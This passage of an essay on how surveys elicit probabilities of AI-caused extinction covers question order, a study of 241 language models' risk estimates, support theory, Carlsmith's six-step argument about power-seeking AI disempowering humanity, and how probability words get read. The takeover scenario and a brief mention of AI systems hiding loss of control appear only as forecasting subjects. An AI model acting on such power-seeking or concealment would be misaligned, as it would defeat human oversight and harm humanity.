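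Neither the paper nor its appendices compares the later answers of the two halves. Grace mentions the order in her FAQ only to show that the survey doesn't concentrate on extinction from the start. Whether the order changed the answers is therefore unknown, but the data needed to check are public. AI Impacts has published the cleaned responses, and in December 2024 it released a reanalysis of the survey with open-source code. Because AI Impacts assigned each set of questions independently, a researcher could compare the halves across all three extinction wordings together. The standard error of the difference in means would be about 0.9 percentage points, so the comparison would clearly detect a three-point shift but not a one-point shift.

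The order of the survey's questions was also fixed. All respondents gave a probability for "extremely bad" outcomes before they reached the extinction question, and that first number could have anchored the second. Some of the similarity between the medians on the two kinds of question may therefore come from people remembering their first answer. They didn't simply copy it, since the mean was 9% for extremely bad outcomes and 14.4% to 19.4% on the three extinction wordings. Swapping the two questions for a random half of the respondents would show how much the first answer affects the second.

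### 241 language models and one wording

Language models learn from large amounts of text, including news reports and papers about earlier surveys, so published figures may influence them more than they influence any human respondent. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Julian Kauk of Friedrich Schiller University Jena asked 241 models the researcher survey's question in its general wording on 6 November 2026. He asked each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered and compared the models by their average answers at the default setting.

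The models' median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. For the researchers who answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. The models' standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, a fifth of the researchers'. Averaging five runs makes the models look slightly more alike than they are, but judging by the study's reliability figures, single runs would probably still have a standard deviation of only about six points.

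Agreement among 241 models is much weaker evidence than agreement among 241 independent forecasters, because developers train the models on overlapping collections of text. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect that text, including published polls of experts, as well as the choices developers made in training the models to behave well. In 18% of the answers, the model's explanation mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters.

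The models didn't repeat the best-known answer to the question, however, which is a median of 5%. Ten per cent is Ord's estimate, the median for the loss-of-control wording, and a figure between the researchers' median and their mean. With so many published numbers nearby, an echo could easily produce 10%, and so could a model that had worked the answer out for itself. The other patterns are just as ambiguous:

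- Newer models agreed more closely. The standard deviation was 5.5 points for those released before March 5, 2026 and 3.4 for later ones. They may understand AI better, or they may share more training text.
- More expensive models gave higher figures, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the dearest. Price is a rough guide to capability, but more capable models may also remember more of what people have published.
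- More reasoning hardly changed the estimates. That would be natural if the models were recalling a number, and also if they had already reached a well-founded one.

So the design can't show whether a model is repeating published estimates or making an independent judgement. Kauk used one English wording, and the question and its published answers could have been in every model's training data. He suggests varying the wording, language and context, and checking whether the answers stay the same when developers leave published estimates out of the training text. Only the last would test directly for repetition, and it is expensive because it requires training a model.

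Kauk copied the researchers' question word for word, but the same message also asked the model to choose among four causes of the disaster and described each one, with examples such as terrorists using AI to create pathogens and AI systems hiding the fact that they were out of control. The models had therefore read about several routes to catastrophe before they gave a probability, while the researchers saw only the question. Part of the gap between the two medians may come from this extra text. The models could use as many decimal places as they liked, so a whole-number scale can't have raised their answers.

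Kauk's 3,330 requests cost about $35 in total, less than AI Impacts paid each researcher. At that price, someone could run the two-by-two experiment on language models in an afternoon. It would show whether the 10% figure stays the same when the format changes or a list of rare events is added, though people might react quite differently.

### Rules for examples, background and order

The safest choice is to give no example probabilities. If a pilot shows that respondents can't use the scale without help, the examples should cover the whole range evenly, such as 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, and none should involve AI or human extinction. At least two randomly assigned groups should see lists that end at different points. The difference between the groups' medians measures how much the choice of examples affects answers.

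Earlier estimates are useful to forecasters who have months to study a question, and hiding them would be artificial. Researchers should still collect one answer before showing the estimates and another afterwards. They can also ask whether the respondent had seen a published figure before the survey, and which one, but this question must come last because it reminds people of the figure.

Researchers should randomize the order of the question blocks where the survey software allows it. Putting extinction first for everyone keeps other questions from influencing the answers about it, but it also suggests that the survey is about extinction and may drive some respondents away. Randomizing adds no expense and lets the researchers measure the effect of order. They then need to make that comparison and publish it, even if it shows no difference.

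The report should reproduce the page as respondents saw it, including the examples, the ends of the scale, any linked documents and the questions that came before. It should give each median next to the version that produced it. A pooled figure can follow, but if the medians differ by a factor of ten, it mostly reflects how many people the researchers assigned to each version.

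## Asking about the whole risk or about its parts

Researchers can ask for the chance of an AI catastrophe as a whole, leaving respondents to think of the ways it might happen, or they can ask about its parts and combine the answers. If the parts are alternative causes, such as misuse, loss of control or a war, any one of which would be enough, researchers add the probabilities. If the parts are steps that all have to happen, such as companies building dangerous systems, deploying them and then failing to correct them, researchers multiply the probabilities. Listing causes usually raises the total estimate, and listing steps probably lowers it, although the evidence for the second effect is weaker.

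### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained the effect of lists in *Support Theory* (1994). In ordinary probability theory, a probability belongs to an event, so two descriptions of the same event must have the same probability. Tversky and Koehler proposed that people judge descriptions instead. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence that the person can call to mind for it. The judged probability of A, when the alternative is B, is

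P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s(A) is the support for A and s(B) the support for B.

Suppose a respondent's support for "AI causes human extinction" is 1 and their support for "it doesn't" is 19, so their answer is 1/20, or 5%. Rewording the event as "AI causes human extinction through an engineered virus, a war, a loss of control or in some other way" doesn't change it, but the list may remind them of evidence they had overlooked. If their support doubles to 2, their answer becomes 2/21, or 9.5%. Psychologists call this unpacking, and it works on the alternative too. If the question instead lists ways humanity could stay safe, such as regulation or better engineering, and support for survival doubles to 38, the answer falls to 1/39, or 2.6%.

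In Tversky and Koehler's best-known experiment, Stanford undergraduates judged the likely cause of death of a random person among those who die each year in the United States. Students who judged natural causes as a whole gave an average of 58%. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages (22%, 18% and 33%) added up to 73%. The gap was wider for unnatural causes, which averaged 32% when judged as a whole and 53% when accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes were judged separately and added up. Accidents alone averaged 32%, the same as all unnatural causes together. Psychologists call such answers subadditive because the probability given to the whole is smaller than the sum of the probabilities given to its parts.

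In 1997, Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky revised the theory to separate two effects. Listing the parts within one question raises the support somewhat, and asking about each part separately and adding the answers can raise the total further.

Expertise doesn't remove the effect. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues described a heart attack patient to doctors and asked each doctor for the probability of one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to living more than ten more years. The four outcomes covered every possibility, but the average probabilities added up to 164% instead of 100%. In another study, 32 men with experience planning searches for missing people rated it more likely that a fictional missing person had left the search area after they had considered five ways that could have happened.

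Many people who study AI risk have already thought through the usual causes, so a list of them would remind these people of little. Listing causes should have the largest effect on members of the public who are new to the question.

Tversky and Koehler found less subadditivity when people estimated how often something happens than when they judged the probability of a single case. But their subjects were estimating things that happen many times, so asking people to count imagined futures may not reduce subadditivity in the same way.

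Later experiments showed that a list can also lower an answer. When researchers listed typical examples of a category, the judged probability stayed about the same, but when they listed unusual ones, it fell. For example, students gave a lower probability to death from natural causes when the question named natural causes that kill few people. They probably took the examples as a hint about what the category meant and pictured something rarer than they otherwise would have. Asking about the probability that "AI causes human extinction through a faulty medical robot, a hacked power station or in some other way" might similarly produce lower answers than the plain question. So the effect of a list depends on whether its items seem more convincing than the ones respondents would have thought of themselves.

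### Adding up the causes of a catastrophe

In its surveys of researchers, AI Impacts has never compared the general extinction question with a version that lists several causes. The loss-of-control wording, which drew higher estimates, names only one cause.

Asking for a separate probability for each cause creates another problem, because the causes of an AI catastrophe overlap. During a war, someone might use AI to design a virus, or a government might lose control of its weapons. A respondent who gives 3% to misuse, 3% to war and 4% to loss of control could consistently give 7% to the whole, because the sum of 10% counts some futures twice. Tversky and Koehler's causes of death did not overlap, so overlap can't explain why their students' estimates for the parts added up to more than the estimate for the whole. To get figures that should add up, the question has to ask how likely each cause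 is to be the main one, or to come first.

Small overestimates also add up. Suppose a survey asks about ten causes and a respondent believes each has a 1 in 10,000 chance. If they think they have to type whole numbers and don't want to rule anything out, they will type 1% ten times. The total is then 10%, although they believe it is about 0.1%. A researcher could raise the total further by adding more causes to the list.

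### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divided the risk into steps instead of causes. He was then at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and wanted to state the case for worrying about AI as an argument whose parts other people could dispute. The argument has six premises about the period up to 2070. He gave each premise a probability that assumes all the earlier premises are true, so the six probabilities can be multiplied. The last column of the table shows the answers of a group of superforecasters in 2023.

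| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands power, and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
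| Some deployed systems seek power in this way and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith's cumulative probability is 52% after two premises, 21% after three, 14% after four and 5.4% after five. The last premise hardly changes it.

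The product changes a lot when the probability of every premise shifts slightly in the same direction. Adding ten points to each of Carlsmith's probabilities, with the last capped at 100%, would raise the total to 13%, and subtracting ten points from each would lower it to 1.6%. Few people could say with confidence whether the chance of strong incentives is 80% or 90%, so two people who agree about nearly everything could get totals that differ by a factor of eight. Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises and got totals from about 1% to about 40%. He also wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about.

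In May 2022, he added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10%. He gave only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises' probabilities he had changed. The estimate could have doubled without him changing his mind about anything important, since raising each probability by ten percentage points would have been enough.

Carlsmith also meant the 5% as a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if a premise is false. For instance, people might build such systems out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives. He would have added "maybe" a percentage point or two for such cases. He left out disasters that don't involve AI seeking power, such as people using AI to seize control themselves. Surveys that ask about AI catastrophe in general include those.

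### What the superforecasters answered

Open Philanthropy later paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to ask superforecasters about the same premises. The superforecasters first wrote reviews of the report and gave probabilities on their own, then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined in. After a final round of updates in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median for each premise.

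The superforecasters also gave a probability that all six premises were true, and their median was 1%. Multiplying their medians for the separate premises gives 0.2%. Dividing the question into steps may have lowered the answer, but multiplying medians can produce such a gap even if everyone's answers are consistent. Suppose three people judge two steps. One gives 10% and 100%, another 100% and 10%, and the third 10% and 10%. Multiplying each person's two answers gives 10%, 10% and 1%, so the median overall probability is 10%. But the median for each step is 10%, and multiplying those gives 1%.

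Comparing the product of each superforecaster's step-by-step probabilities with their overall estimate would settle this. The survey asked them whether the two differed and in which direction, because of the worry that splitting the question into steps biases the result.

They also answered a question with fewer steps. They gave a 6% chance that, if artificial general intelligence exists by 2070, a loss of control over it leads to an existential catastrophe by 2200. They put the chance of its existing by 2070 at 40%, which implies about a 2.4% chance of catastrophe by this route. The longer period accounts for some of the difference from 1%, and the definitions of the AI also differ, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the number of steps.

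The six premises clearly show where Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed, which can't be seen from the totals of 5% and 1%. The product of the superforecasters' probabilities was twice Carlsmith's on the first three premises, but about a fiftieth of his on the last three. They expected people to build dangerous systems and find them hard to make safe, but thought it very unlikely that the damage would grow into the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

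Carlsmith pointed out that the last premise is partly about ethics, since it depends on whether a future run by AI systems would be bad. Without that premise, the products of the remaining premises are 5.4% and 0.5%. The gap is still tenfold, but a good part of the original 25-fold gap came from a question that forecasting skill doesn't settle.

### Does multiplying steps bias the answer downwards?

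In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver named six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination for president, and gave him at most a 50% chance at each. Six 50% chances multiplied together give 1.6%, and Silver's overall estimate was 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's reasoning then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but the probability on prediction markets was about 75%.

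Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, used Silver's estimate in *The multiple stage fallacy* to criticise the general method of multiplying probabilities across stages. Arbital's encyclopedia entry of the same name concedes that a low estimate of Trump's chances may have been reasonable in 2015. Silver's mistake was to expect that Trump, after getting through four stages, would still have only an even chance at each remaining one.

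Such estimates can go wrong in several ways. People may multiply the chances of the steps as seen from today, instead of assuming at each step that the earlier ones have happened. Even people who know to assume this may not adjust their estimates enough when they are only imagining the earlier steps. People may also overlook other routes to the same outcome. And since many people avoid very high probabilities, every extra step lowers the total. Someone who never gives a step more than 80% can't give more than 11% to an event described in ten steps, even if each step is almost certain.

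In Carlsmith's argument, the earlier steps are particularly hard to imagine when estimating the fifth premise. Forecasters must assume that AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage by seeking power that nobody meant them to have, in a world where the warnings have failed and companies have deployed the systems anyway. A forecaster who thinks about today's governments and companies will give a lower probability than one who imagines a world where they have already failed.

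The blogger jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defended estimating a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, after Yudkowsky used one of his posts as a bad example. That post estimated the chance that someone frozen after death would one day be revived. He wrote that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps and could see only one plausible route to revival. He agreed that it is hard to imagine the earlier steps properly, and treated this as a reason to take such estimates less seriously, but he still thought they were better than guessing the whole. His main evidence was that businesses estimate how many visitors to a website will buy something much better by multiplying the rates for each stage than by guessing the overall rate.

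That comparison doesn't help much with AI, because a business can measure how many people pass each stage, while nobody can measure how often misaligned systems disempower humanity. But Trump's nomination doesn't show that the method is biased, because it is only one surprising result.

Carlsmith discusses this criticism and replies that a direct estimate can also mislead, because it can hide how many things have to happen. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. These multiply to 4.6%, so he again arrived at about 5%. If the criticism is right, fewer steps should give a higher total, but here the total was slightly lower. However, he acknowledges that he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises, so he probably knew where he would end up. A better test would give the three-premise version to one random group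 of forecasters and the six-premise version to another.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, objected in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that 5% was much too low. His own estimate had three steps. He gave 85% to the technology arriving by 2070, 95% to its being difficult to make safe, and 95% to catastrophe if both were true, which comes to 77%. Carlsmith's three-premise version has the same number of steps, so the gap between 5% and 77% comes from their disagreement about AI rather than from the number of steps.

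Another of Soares's objections is harder to answer. He thinks it is more natural to ask what has to go right for humanity to survive. Suppose a cautious person gives 80% to any step that seems likely. If an argument lists six steps to catastrophe, they will put the chance of catastrophe at 26%. If it lists six things that must go right for humanity to be safe, they will put the chance of safety at 26%, which leaves 74% for catastrophe. Another reviewer of Carlsmith's report similarly complained that the argument treats safety as the default, when it could be something people have to achieve.

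Support theory predicts the same bias. Every step that catastrophe requires is also a point where someone could prevent it, so listing the steps also lists ways to avoid catastrophe. Carlsmith restated his premises in positive terms and got about 95% for avoiding catastrophe, but he only turned each premise into its opposite and didn't ask what would have to go right.

### Dividing 100% among several outcomes

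Surveys can also ask people to divide 100% among a set of outcomes. The answers then have to add up, which prevents subadditivity, but they depend on how the researcher divides up the possibilities.

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked people to estimate the probabilities of different reasons why a car might not start, using a diagram that listed them. People who saw the full diagram gave about 8% to "all other problems". Another group saw the diagram with several branches removed, and should have given about 47% to "all other problems" to cover the missing causes. They gave only 14%, and most of the missing probability went to the causes still shown.

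In 2005, Craig Fox and Robert Clemen called the general pattern partition dependence. Their explanation was that people begin by giving every option an equal probability, then adjust towards what they believe, but not far enough. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, though even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

The researcher survey's question about the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence is of this kind. Respondents divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023, Grace and colleagues got a mean of 9% for "extremely bad", well below the 14.4% to 19.4% from the three direct questions. An even split gives each of the five outcomes 20% but gives "it happens" 50% when the only other option is "it doesn't", so partition dependence would raise answers to the direct questions more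 than answers to this one.

A simple model shows how large the pull would have to be. Suppose that each average answer is a mixture of what people believe and an even split, with a weight *w* on the even split:

answer = (1 − *w*) × belief + *w* × (1 / number of options)

The five-outcome question gives 9% = (1 − *w*) × belief + *w* × 20%, and the general wording of the direct question gives 16.2% = (1 − *w*) × belief + *w* × 50%. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 7.2% = *w* × 30%, so the weight *w* is 24% and the belief is about 5.5%. Using the 100-year wording's 14.4% instead gives a weight of 18% and a belief of 6.6%.

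This model is only an illustration, and it fits the survey's data badly. If every respondent gave a weight of 24% to the even split, nobody could answer below 12% on the direct question, yet more than half answered 5% or less. The model makes more sense as a description of the group, in which about a quarter of people choose an even split and the rest say what they believe.

The 2022 survey is a bigger problem. In 2022, the mean for "extremely bad" was 14%, and the general wording got 15.7%. The same calculation gives a weight of 6% and a belief of nearly 14%. Researchers' habits in filling in boxes are very unlikely to have changed that much in a year. Only 149 people answered the general wording in 2022, so chance may explain some of the difference, but the two rounds don't support a single value for the pull.

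The questions also differ in other ways that could account for the gap:

- Respondents to the five-outcome question assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. That should raise their answers, so it can't explain why they are lower.
- "Future AI advances" could include less capable systems that people misuse, which the five-outcome question leaves out.
- Some people may regard permanent disempowerment as bad without being "extremely bad".
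- Respondents always saw the five outcomes first.
- The five outcomes include good ones. Support theory predicts that describing the alternatives to extinction will lower the answer, even if nobody is drawn towards equal shares.

An experiment could distinguish the last explanation from partition dependence by asking everyone to divide 100% among five outcomes. One random group would see a single catastrophe and four other outcomes. The other would see extinction, the collapse of civilisation and disempowerment as separate outcomes, plus two others. With a weight of 24% and a belief of 5.5%, the model predicts a total of about 9% for catastrophe in the first group and 19% in the second. To test whether describing the outcomes matters, a third group could see five options, with only brief labels for the four non-catastrophic ones.

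### Too few scenarios of progress

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum made a similar complaint about a survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. Panel members considered three scenarios for AI progress by 2030, from slow to rapid, and predicted which one people would later judge to match events best. The critic argued that the choice and wording of the scenarios could have shaped the results, and that the Institute couldn't know how much without trying another version. The critic gave the example of someone who thinks there is a 51% chance of sudden, enormous progress by 2030 and a 49% chance of almost none. Because there is no option for almost no progress, this person has to put that 49% under "slow".

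The complaint is reasonable, but the size of the effect is unknown. If the panel put the same 24% weight on the even split as in the illustration, adding a fourth scenario of almost no progress would take about two percentage points each from "rapid" and the middle scenario, and raise the share at or below "slow" by four. That would barely change a headline about rapid progress. The effect would be larger if the added scenario made people realise that progress might stall, but that would be closer to unpacking than to spreading probability evenly across the options.

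The critic also pointed out that experts disagreed about what the scenarios meant. Some thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, while the critic thought it was far from doing so. Adding options doesn't solve this problem, and could make it worse if the new scenarios are hard to tell apart from the old ones.

### Asking for the whole and the parts together

A survey with enough time can ask about both the whole risk and its parts. It should ask about the whole first, because working through six steps or ten causes influences the answer respondents then give for the whole. After the questions about the parts, the survey can multiply or add each person's answers, show them the result next to their first answer, and ask which they believe. Their choice is more informative than either number alone, although some people will accept the calculated figure just because a computer produced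 it.

If a question lists causes of catastrophe, it should include "some other cause" and describe ways of avoiding catastrophe in about as much detail. Exact balance is impossible because nobody knows how many ways there are. Researchers can randomly assign groups to see lists of different lengths, both of causes and of ways to avoid catastrophe, and measure how much the median probability changes.

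Breaking the risk into steps is most useful for finding out why people disagree. A forecaster who multiplies the probabilities of the steps to get a headline figure should also estimate the chance of reaching the same outcome by other routes, and say whether the published total includes it.

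## Words in place of numbers

Many public statements about AI catastrophe use words instead of percentages. Scientists call extinction "possible" or see a "meaningful risk" of it, and pollsters ask whether it is "somewhat likely". Words are easier to give than numbers and don't suggest more precision than the speaker has, but two people can use the same word for very different probabilities.

### What people mean by "likely"

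In March 1951, American intelligence agencies told the government that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, thought the odds were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what the phrase meant, and was startled by the answer because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. As Kent recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability*, he then asked the board members who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 in favour of an attack, and the highest was 80 to 20.

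Kent and a colleague tried to fix the meanings of such phrases. They began with eleven phrases and gave each a number, but decided that the evidence in their field was too poor for such fine distinctions. Their second attempt had five bands:

- almost certain, 93% give or take 6 points
- probable, 75% give or take 12
- chances about even, 50% give or take 10
- probably not, 30% give or take 10
- almost certainly not, 7% give or take 5

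Kent reserved "possible" and synonyms such as "could" and "might" for events whose odds nobody could estimate. He also wanted analysts to stop strengthening the word with adjectives, as in "serious possibility".

Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* describes a survey in which 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers gave each of 41 expressions a value from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. The analysts largely agreed on some phrases without needing rules to define them. Among them, 83% put "likely" within ten points of 70%, and 99% put "almost certainly" within ten points of 90%. Only 49% came within ten points of the most common answer for "serious possibility", and the main range of answers ran from 25% to 95%.

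The most common value for "could" was 50%, although the word is compatible with any probability above zero. This is partly because Wark recorded the mean when someone marked several values, so a person who thought "possible" covered everything from 10% to 90% counted as saying 50%. But some respondents may have understood "could" as an even chance, and members of the public who read that AI "could" kill everyone may do the same.

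According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, several literature reviews suggest that each person interprets a probability word fairly consistently over time, but that interpretations differ widely between people. Some studies dispute that individuals are consistent, because context can change what a word means to the same person.

### Readers drift towards the middle

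The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses a fixed list of phrases, each with an official probability range. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand these phrases. They paid 223 people from a university community $10 each to read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and estimate the probability its authors intended each to convey. Some saw only the phrases, some could also click to see the official ranges, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each phrase. The table shows the median estimates, with the first two groups combined.

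| Phrase | Official meaning | Median reading, no numbers in the sentence | Median reading, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers in the sentence, readers interpreted the extreme phrases as probabilities closer to 50%, and their median estimate for "very unlikely" was the same as for "unlikely". The official table helped little. Among people who could open it, 19% of the ranges they gave were entirely within the official ones, compared with 13% among people who couldn't.

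A later study found the same pattern well beyond one American campus, in almost 11,000 responses across 17 languages. Budescu (2016) summarises it in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*. In all 25 samples, readers took the statements to be less extreme than the IPCC intended, and printing the numbers beside the words brought readers' interpretations closer to the intended meaning. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes that researchers agree in criticising the use of such words alone.

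Some of the pull towards the middle probably arises because someone who misreads "very unlikely" can err downwards by at most ten percentage points but upwards by ninety. This pull matters for AI risk because many forecasts are near zero. If a superforecaster believes the tournament's median of 0.38% and describes extinction as "very unlikely", the typical reader may think of 33%, almost 90 times higher. Nobody has run this test on sentences about extinction, so the true factor could be quite different.

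People's choice of words also seems to depend on how bad the outcome is. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less when it described triggering an avalanche, and one took it to mean 8 slopes in 100. This may be because a 10% chance of an avalanche already seems high to them. By Kent's table, a 10% chance of human extinction would be "almost certainly not". Under American intelligence guidelines, which *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) used to test ways of putting numbers beside words, it would be "very unlikely (5–20%)". Few people who believed there was a 10% chance of everyone dying would use either phrase.

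### The statements of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and added a number. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

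The first part shows almost nothing about what probability Hubinger has in mind. Someone who gives extinction one chance in a million can agree that AI could cause it. The exclamation mark and "earnestly" show strong feeling, and a reader may reasonably guess that he wouldn't write like this about a one-in-a-million risk, but that is a guess about his character. The second part is much more informative because it gives an outcome, a period and a minimum probability, though it gives no maximum, so 11% and 80% both fit.

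The subject also changes between the two parts, from the "we" who believe that AI could kill everyone to the "I" who puts the chance above 10%, so the second part is no evidence that Anthropic's staff share the estimate. Samuel Marks, a colleague, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned, but this comparison doesn't show how concerned any of them are.

The summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* attributes the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and gives the period as "this decade". The article itself correctly attributes it to Hubinger alone and gives the period as "within the next decade". His period runs until September 2036, while this decade has only about four years left. If the risk were constant, a 10% chance over ten years would be about 4% over four, so the summary implies more than double the near-term risk.

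The summary also refers to a chance that AI "could" wipe out humanity. Taken literally, that is the probability that AI will be capable of killing everyone, which is higher than the probability that it will do so. A person might give 60% to the first and 5% to the second. Most people who use the phrase probably mean the second, but a survey question should specify which probability respondents are to estimate.

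According to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026), a presenter on the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Geoffrey Hinton if he put the chance that AI "could" wipe out humanity in the next ten years above 10%. Hinton answered that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" and that nobody knows how to estimate it. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he also said it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%.

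A reader can infer from this that Hinton thinks 10% is defensible and 1% is too low to rely on, but not that 10% is his own best estimate, because he might have found 5% or 25% "not unreasonable" too. The 10% figure also came from the question, so it could have acted as an anchor. Anchoring can't fully explain his answer, though, because he has named similar figures elsewhere. In a Guardian interview the following month, he put the chance of extinction within the next few decades at 10% to 20%, according to DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, a Chinese account of the interview.

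By the same account, Hinton said he wasn't making a prediction. He wanted to convey that something extremely serious might happen, and compared the risk to that of a car with a 10% chance of overturning, which nobody would get into. If so, he uses "10%" much as other people use "serious", and precise arithmetic with it would be a mistake. For example, a constant 10% a decade would come to 27% over three decades, more than the top of his range. He may expect most of the danger to come early, or he may not have intended the 10% and the range to match.

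Paul Christiano, a longtime AI safety researcher, saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" but gave no number (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). A reader can infer that he thinks the risk is large enough to act on, but for an outcome this bad, that could mean 1% or 30%. "The very near term" also has no end date. The headline refers to human extinction, while Christiano's statement is about losing control of AI, a different outcome that could lead to extinction.

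International Business Times Australia lists Hinton's 10%, Hubinger's figure, a range of 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's near-certainty as "different numbers on the same claim". Only Hinton's and Hubinger's estimates are for the same outcome over the same period. Amodei's range is for a catastrophe for civilisation, and Yudkowsky's claim is conditional on someone building superhuman AI with present methods.

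### Agreeing to a priority

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that the whole world should make it a priority to reduce the danger of AI causing human extinction, "alongside" threats on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and company leaders signed it. Pollsters have since asked survey respondents whether they agree with it.

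A statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority contains no probability. Whether a person agrees with it depends on how likely they think extinction is, how bad it would be and how much anyone can do about it. Someone who thinks the chance is 0.1% might agree because the loss would be so great. Someone who thinks it is 20% might disagree because they believe nobody can prevent it, or because they think another problem is more urgent.

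*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites two polls with this wording. In a July 2023 YouGov poll, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed, and in a 2024 survey, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. Rethink Priorities separately asked Americans about the same sentence and estimated that 59% of the population agreed and 26% disagreed.

To find out why people disagree, Rethink Priorities recruited another 1,101 Americans online and asked them to explain their answers. It sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into categories, and one explanation could fall into several.

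- 36% said that other problems mattered more, often climate change.
- 23.4% said that AI would not cause extinction.
- 21.6% said that AI was not a threat yet.
- 8.8% said that AI would stay under human control, and another 8.8% mentioned its benefits.
- 5% said that AI wasn't capable of such harm, and 2.9% dismissed the idea as science fiction.

Fewer than a quarter of the dissenters gave disbelief in extinction as their reason. Others may have disbelieved it without saying so, and the reasons people give for their opinions are not always the real ones. But many were clearly objecting to the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics, which is ambiguous because "alongside" could mean that AI is equally important, that it belongs to the same class of problem, or only that governments should work on all of them.

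Among dissenters, 43.3% of those below the median age mentioned other priorities, compared with 27.8% of older ones. This may help explain the low agreement at Harvard, but the survey shows only why young dissenters disagreed. It does not show that young people were more likely to disagree. The two samples also differ in many ways besides age, including the year of the survey.

### Shares of people and probabilities

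The result of a poll with verbal answers is the share of people who chose each answer. In an early YouGov poll, 44% of respondents called extinction by AI "very" or "somewhat" likely. This is easy to misremember as a 44% chance of extinction, though perhaps no respondent would have given that probability.

Suppose everyone in a country gives extinction a 20% chance, and a poll asks whether it is at least "somewhat likely". If they all regard 20% as "somewhat likely", 100% will say yes. If they would only call something likely above 50%, 0% will say yes. The result depends entirely on what people think the word means, since their beliefs are the same in both cases.

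Polls that ask for numbers give some idea of what probabilities Americans call "likely". Rethink Priorities found a median of about 15% for extinction by AI before 2100. The most common answers were around 1%, and 13% of people said zero. If its respondents and YouGov's held the same views, and the people who told YouGov "likely" were those with the highest probabilities, some of them must use the word for chances not far above 15%. The comparison is rough because YouGov's question had no time limit, which should have raised the share who said "likely".

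In February 2023, Monmouth University asked Americans how worried they were that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and 55% were "very" or "somewhat" worried. David Moss of Rethink Priorities objects that such questions mix a feeling with a belief about what will happen. One person can worry more about a 1% chance of extinction than another does about a 20% chance.

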